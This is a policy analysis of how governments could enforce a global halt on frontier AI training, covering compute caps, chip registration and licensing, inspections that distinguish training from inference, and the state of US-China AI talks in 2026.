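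The simplest way to halt frontier AI would be to stop making AI chips altogether. Rival governments could check this with satellite images and electricity data, because they would only need to know that the factories were idle. Barnett and colleagues suggest that if governments did this early enough, they might delay dangerous AI by decades, perhaps without controlling existing chips.

By late 2026 that looks too optimistic. At Heron's useful speed, the chips at Colossus 2 alone could perform 1.4 × 10^28 operations in nine months, 28 times the compute used to train Grok 4, the largest training run with a published estimate. Even if factories stopped making AI chips, developers could use that site's hardware to keep training compute growing 5× a year for about two years. Governments would therefore also have to control the chips already sold.

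### Chips already sold

The MIRI draft agreement would require owners to register any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and keep it in a monitored facility. Large data centres could stay where they are. Owners of small clusters might have to move them, but they would still own the chips and could use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

Inspectors would start with the biggest sites. The plan allows one day to start monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents, ten days for those above 1,000 and 100 days for those above 100. The smallest could take two years, although the draft's legal text gives countries only 120 days to register everything. The one-day deadline is realistic only if intelligence agencies have already made a list of the largest clusters.

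They could find the largest sites by their electricity use. Even a data centre hidden inside a mountain would need power. According to the online supplement, running 10,000 advanced chips on diesel would take about one tanker of fuel a day, and 200,000 chips would take about 20 tankers. Small clusters are much harder to find, as the table below shows. The times in the table come from Scher and colleagues, who assume that the chips use 8-bit arithmetic at half their theoretical speed.

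| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to perform 10^24 operations | How hard to find |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | Probably difficult |
| 16 | 2 years | Harder still |

The middle column matters because the draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100 chips into China. If the number were 100,000 and inspectors found 99% of them, the remaining 1,000, running together at Heron's useful speed, could perform 1.3 × 10^25 operations in a year. That is 13 times the limit and more than half the computation used to train GPT-4.

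A search could therefore probably find any site able to train a Heron-scale model within a few months, but it would probably miss some clusters that could break the draft's own limit. How much this matters depends on how dangerous a model of that size could become, which depends on algorithms.

### Telling training from inference

The draft would let people keep using existing models, so inspectors would have to distinguish training a model from running one. One method uses the connections between chips. In ordinary training, servers constantly exchange updates to the model's weights, while copies of a finished model hardly need to communicate.

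If inspectors limited the links between Heron's 16-chip servers to 25 gigabits a second but left the fast connections inside each server, the copies could still answer users. But sending one terabyte of adjustments between servers would take more than five minutes, and a training run that needed as many exchanges as DeepSeek-V3's 235,000 would spend about 2.4 years on them.

Developers could get around this with the methods behind decentralised training. Exchanging adjustments only once every 500 steps would cut the 2.4 years to less than two days. The draft therefore also restricts research on training across scattered machines. Reinforcement learning makes inspection even harder, because it consists largely of running the model to generate attempts, which looks like inference from outside.

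Inspectors would therefore need several kinds of evidence. They could measure power use and network traffic, install tamper-proof cameras, and ask operators to declare what each group of chips was doing. They could then rerun a sample of the declared work and check whether the results matched. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals, so there is a precedent for permanent monitoring on this scale.

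A country that wanted to cheat would avoid the registered sites. Under the draft, a government could ask for a surprise inspection of a suspected site, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. Each country would have to accept up to 20 such inspections a year. But every inspection would need the consent of all members of the executive council. At first the only members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory.

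This is a serious weakness, although a veto would make the other side suspicious. To compensate, the draft relies on spies and whistleblowers, and it would oblige member countries to offer whistleblowers asylum. A secret frontier project would need many people with rare skills. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably hundreds are critical to frontier development. Other governments might notice if dozens of them disappeared from public life.

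### What people would lose

The draft sets three limits:

- Nobody could train a new model with more than 10^24 operations.
- Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors.
- Nobody could use more than 10^23 operations to train an existing model further.

The first limit is about 1/20 of GPT-4's training compute and 1/350 of Heron's. It would be much tighter than the cap in the Sanders–Casar bill.

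People would keep the models they already have, so a hospital that uses GPT-6 Astra could go on using it. The draft also allows exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. This partly answers the objection that a halt would sacrifice the benefits of AI. But people would miss out on whatever a much better general model might have offered, such as faster drug discovery, and that loss would grow every year. Investors who paid for data centres expecting better models would also lose a lot of money. Whether a halt is worth these losses depends mostly on how likely a catastrophe is, and experts disagree widely about that.

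The draft's permission to run existing models is also starting to look out of date. Scher and colleagues wrote that it wasn't obvious that just running the models of August 2025 would do much to advance the creation of superintelligence. METR has since guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic. If that is roughly right, a company could continue frontier research during a halt by running thousands of copies of an existing model.

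An inspector who saw only power use and network traffic could not tell those copies from copies serving customers. Inspectors would have to see what the models were working on, which would mean reading some private data. The draft acknowledges that controls on inference would need more invasive measures. Such controls would be harder to agree on than controls on training, and the need for them grows as models get better at research.

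### Chips that need a licence

Governments would need fewer inspectors if AI chips enforced the rules. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed chips that work only with a valid operating licence, Axios reports.

In one version, the manufacturer would build a small security circuit into each chip. A regulator would issue a licence as a short file with a digital signature that only the regulator's secret key can produce. The circuit would check the signature, count the chip's operations and stop the chip when the licence runs out. The owner could load a new licence by hand, so the chip would never need an internet connection.

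A licence for 10^21 operations would last one of Heron's training chips about 29 days, and the whole run would need four such licences per chip. A regulator could stop the run by refusing to renew the licences. This would be slower than cutting the power, but it would work even if the regulator didn't know where the chips were.

Chip licensing would work only as well as the security circuit. An owner with a good laboratory might open the chip and disable the counter, or find a flaw in the software that checks licences. A thief who stole the regulator's key could license every chip in the world. Axios notes that versions of the technology already exist, but that manufacturers would need to harden them against sophisticated attacks. Security that stops ordinary customers may not stop a government, which is consistent with the low grade from Barnett and colleagues.

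The CNAS researchers estimated that a design able to resist a capable state would take two to five years to develop, though a weaker version might take only months. More than a year later, in November 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress. Once a design was ready, manufacturers would have to produce the new chips or add the controls to old ones. Scher and colleagues think this might take another year or two if governments were already tracking the chips.

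If the world's computing power kept growing 2.6× a year, old chips without the circuit would make up only about 6% of it after three years. But tens of millions of H100-equivalents would still work without a licence, and Scher and colleagues point out that the danger comes from the number of uncontrolled chips, however small their share.

Nvidia opposes building such controls into its chips. In August 2025, it argued that a kill switch would give hackers and hostile governments a permanent weakness to exploit and damage trust in American technology. The company has a commercial interest in opposing them, since foreign customers may not buy chips that Washington can disable. Its security argument is still good, because if an attacker blocked renewals, hospitals and banks could lose their AI services along with everyone else.

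Offline licences reduce that risk because nobody can send the chip a command to stop. A longer licence also gives owners more time to recover from an attack on the regulator, but it delays a halt by the same amount. A system that had to work in an emergency would need short licences, which make an attack on the regulator most damaging.

Other governments would also find it hard to accept a single government controlling the licences. Scher and colleagues mention chips that need approval from several countries, and kill switches that the United States and China would install in each other's clusters. Either arrangement would deter countries from leaving an agreement, but each country would have to trust a rival not to disable its data centres during an unrelated dispute.

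### How long would a compute cap hold?

Suppose every country adopts a cap of 10^25 operations, as in the Sanders–Casar bill. Call the cap K, and let F be the compute that went into the best existing model. If algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of r each year, then after t years a developer needs only F/r^t to match that model. The cap stops preventing this when:

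F/r^t = K

t = ln(F/K) / ln(r)

The last published estimate of frontier compute is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for Grok 4, so F/K is 50. The table uses three estimates of algorithmic progress and includes MIRI's stricter cap for comparison.

| Algorithmic progress | Cap of 10^25 | Cap of 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| 3× a year | 3.6 years | 5.7 years |
| 6× a year | 2.2 years | 3.5 years |
| 16× a year | 1.4 years | 2.2 years |

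Errors in F don't matter much. If the best model used 10^27 FLOP, as GPT-6 Astra may have, the cap would last three to eight months longer. The rate of algorithmic progress matters far more and is the least certain number in the formula.

A cap would delay further progress for longer than these times, which measure only how long developers would take to get back to models that already exist. Without a cap, developers would increase effective compute 15-fold in the next year if training compute grows 5× a year and algorithms improve 3× a year. Under the 10^25 cap, they would need about six years to reach the same level. If algorithms improved 6× a year, developers would take about four years to match one year of uncapped progress, and at 16× a year, about three.

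The formula assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same rate during the halt, but progress would probably slow. Researchers would have less compute for experiments, investors would have less reason to pay them, and the MIRI draft would ban much of their work. Most of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured also depended on growth in training compute, which a cap would stop.

To include these effects, let q be the fraction of the old rate that survives, measured on a logarithmic scale:

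t = ln(F/K) / (q · ln(r))

| Algorithmic progress before the halt | Full rate continues | Half continues | A quarter continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× a year | 3.6 years | 7.1 years | 14.2 years |
| 6× a year | 2.2 years | 4.4 years | 8.7 years |
| 16× a year | 1.4 years | 2.8 years | 5.6 years |

Other effects would shorten these times. The 16× estimate describes followers catching up with leaders. Developers under a cap would be followers until they matched today's frontier, so the faster rate may apply at first. They could also get more from a capped model by letting it work longer on each question.

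Progress could also come in a sudden jump. Scher and colleagues quote an estimate that the Transformer cut the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 7.2. If that requirement normally falls by a factor of 3 each year, another invention of that size would shorten the time a compute cap stays effective by 1.8 years, perhaps without warning.

Governments could keep lowering the cap. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an expert panel revise it whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than before. But inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters. If algorithms improved 3× a year, a limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall below a single chip within three years to give the same protection. Inspectors would soon have to monitor home computers, which Scher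 and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

MIRI thinks a halt might have to last for decades. A fixed cap of 10^25 would hold for 20 years only if algorithms improved by no more than about 22% a year, far below any central estimate of recent progress in language models. A halt that long would therefore depend more on stopping research than on controlling chips.

Research is much harder to control. The draft would forbid funding, publishing or teaching the banned methods, and governments would interview former AI researchers and monitor where they worked. The United States has treated nuclear weapons designs as secret by default since 1946, even when private citizens produce them, but the courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. AI research also needs much less equipment than nuclear research. The online supplement reasonably predicts that most scientists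 would obey a ban and that the rest would work more slowly without funding or colleagues. A ban might therefore cut progress by half or more, but nobody has tried one.

### A treaty, a pause button or threats of sabotage

People have proposed several ways to organise a halt. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) draws on the treaties against nuclear and chemical weapons, as does MIRI's much more detailed draft. Al Ramiah and colleagues, a group of independent researchers and campaigners, focus on building a "compute pause button" into chips and their supply chain. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that countries deter one another by threatening sabotage.

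| Route | What would stop a developer | Who would have to cooperate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated halt | Legal limits, inspections and, as a last resort, force | The United States and China, then nearly every other country | No government is ready to sign |
| Compute pause button | Limits inside chips, a chip registry and export controls | Chip makers and the governments that regulate them | The most important hardware isn't ready |
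| Threatened sabotage | Fear that a rival will attack the project | Nobody formally | It could start a war |

Al Ramiah and colleagues compare their system to income tax. An employer withholds tax before paying wages, and auditors look for evasion afterwards. Similarly, a chip with a built-in limit would block an illegal training run, and inspectors would look for anyone who had got round the limit. The system is a way to enforce a treaty, not replace one, because somebody would still have to set the limit and manufacturers in every chip-making country would have to build it in.

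MIRI makes a related distinction between building an "off switch" and using it. The off switch is its term for the laws, inspectors and technology that would make a halt possible, which is much broader than the kill switches developers need for a shutdown. MIRI's *Summary* argues that governments could agree to build an off switch without agreeing that they will ever need it. That seems politically easier than agreeing to a halt, and a chip registry would also help governments enforce ordinary export controls. But each government would worry that a rival might press for a halt when it suited the rival.

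Deterrence needs the least agreement. If China believed that an American project was close to a decisive military advantage, it could threaten to attack the project's software or its power supply, and the United States could do the same to China. Both might then hold back. Deterrence requires each side to see what the other is doing. Barnett and Scher (2025) point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that each project's security has to be good enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but weak enough for a rival state to get in. They rate the risk of war as high. Countries might also mistake an ordinary commercial project for a military one.

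Like sabotage, MIRI's draft treaty relies on force. If sanctions failed, it would let members carry out cyberattacks or military strikes against a country trying to build superintelligence, even one that hadn't signed. A country could leave only after giving 12 months' notice and handing over or disabling its large AI clusters. Unlike sabotage alone, a treaty would provide a shared definition of a violation and ways to check a suspicion before anyone attacks, which should make mistakes less likely. It still might not stop a determined country. North Korea, for example, left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

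A halt by one country would achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but ignored other countries, one of those might catch up in a couple of years.

A treaty would also concentrate power. Under the draft, the United States and China could each veto any change to the limits, and other countries would have to accept inspections under rules they couldn't amend. Scher and colleagues reply that without an agreement, between one and ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence, which would concentrate power much more. That won't persuade people who doubt that superintelligence is likely soon, because they will see two powerful governments gaining control of the world's computers to prevent something that may never happen. Barnett and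 Scher rate the risk of lasting authoritarian rule as medium even in their preferred scenario. Public reports, a narrow legal purpose and a larger council would reduce that risk, though a larger council would find it harder to agree.

### What governments have agreed so far

In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold regular talks on AI, which the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", so the dialogue's name doesn't mean that the two governments are negotiating over superintelligence in MIRI's sense.

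*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the Chinese version refers to "AI" throughout. In both, the governments promise to exchange views on risks and benefits and to have a direct channel for reporting AI incidents. Neither statement mentions limits on training, chips or research.

On 10 November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent described the plans for the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen the following week. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them. He also said they would keep competing. In September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

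These talks cover some of the early steps in MIRI's six-stage plan. The incident channel belongs to the second stage, in which the two countries would also tell each other about large training runs in advance and exchange confidential lists of data centres. In the third stage they would negotiate limits on training and test ways to check compliance, and the limits would take effect only in the fourth. Arms-control talks have often begun with modest steps like these, but they have also taken years. The 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals took nine years to negotiate.

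AI may improve too quickly to leave that much time. If METR's latest trend continues, the length of tasks that frontier models can complete will grow about tenfold in a year. With each year of delay, there would also be millions more chips to find, smaller clusters could train more capable models, and AI systems would do more of the research that inspectors would have to monitor.

Some AI companies have also called for a slower pace. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the speed of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. The other two steps need agreement from competitors and governments. But evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI would gain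 experience that treaty inspectors would need, and Barnett and colleagues rate the readiness of auditors of this kind as only medium.
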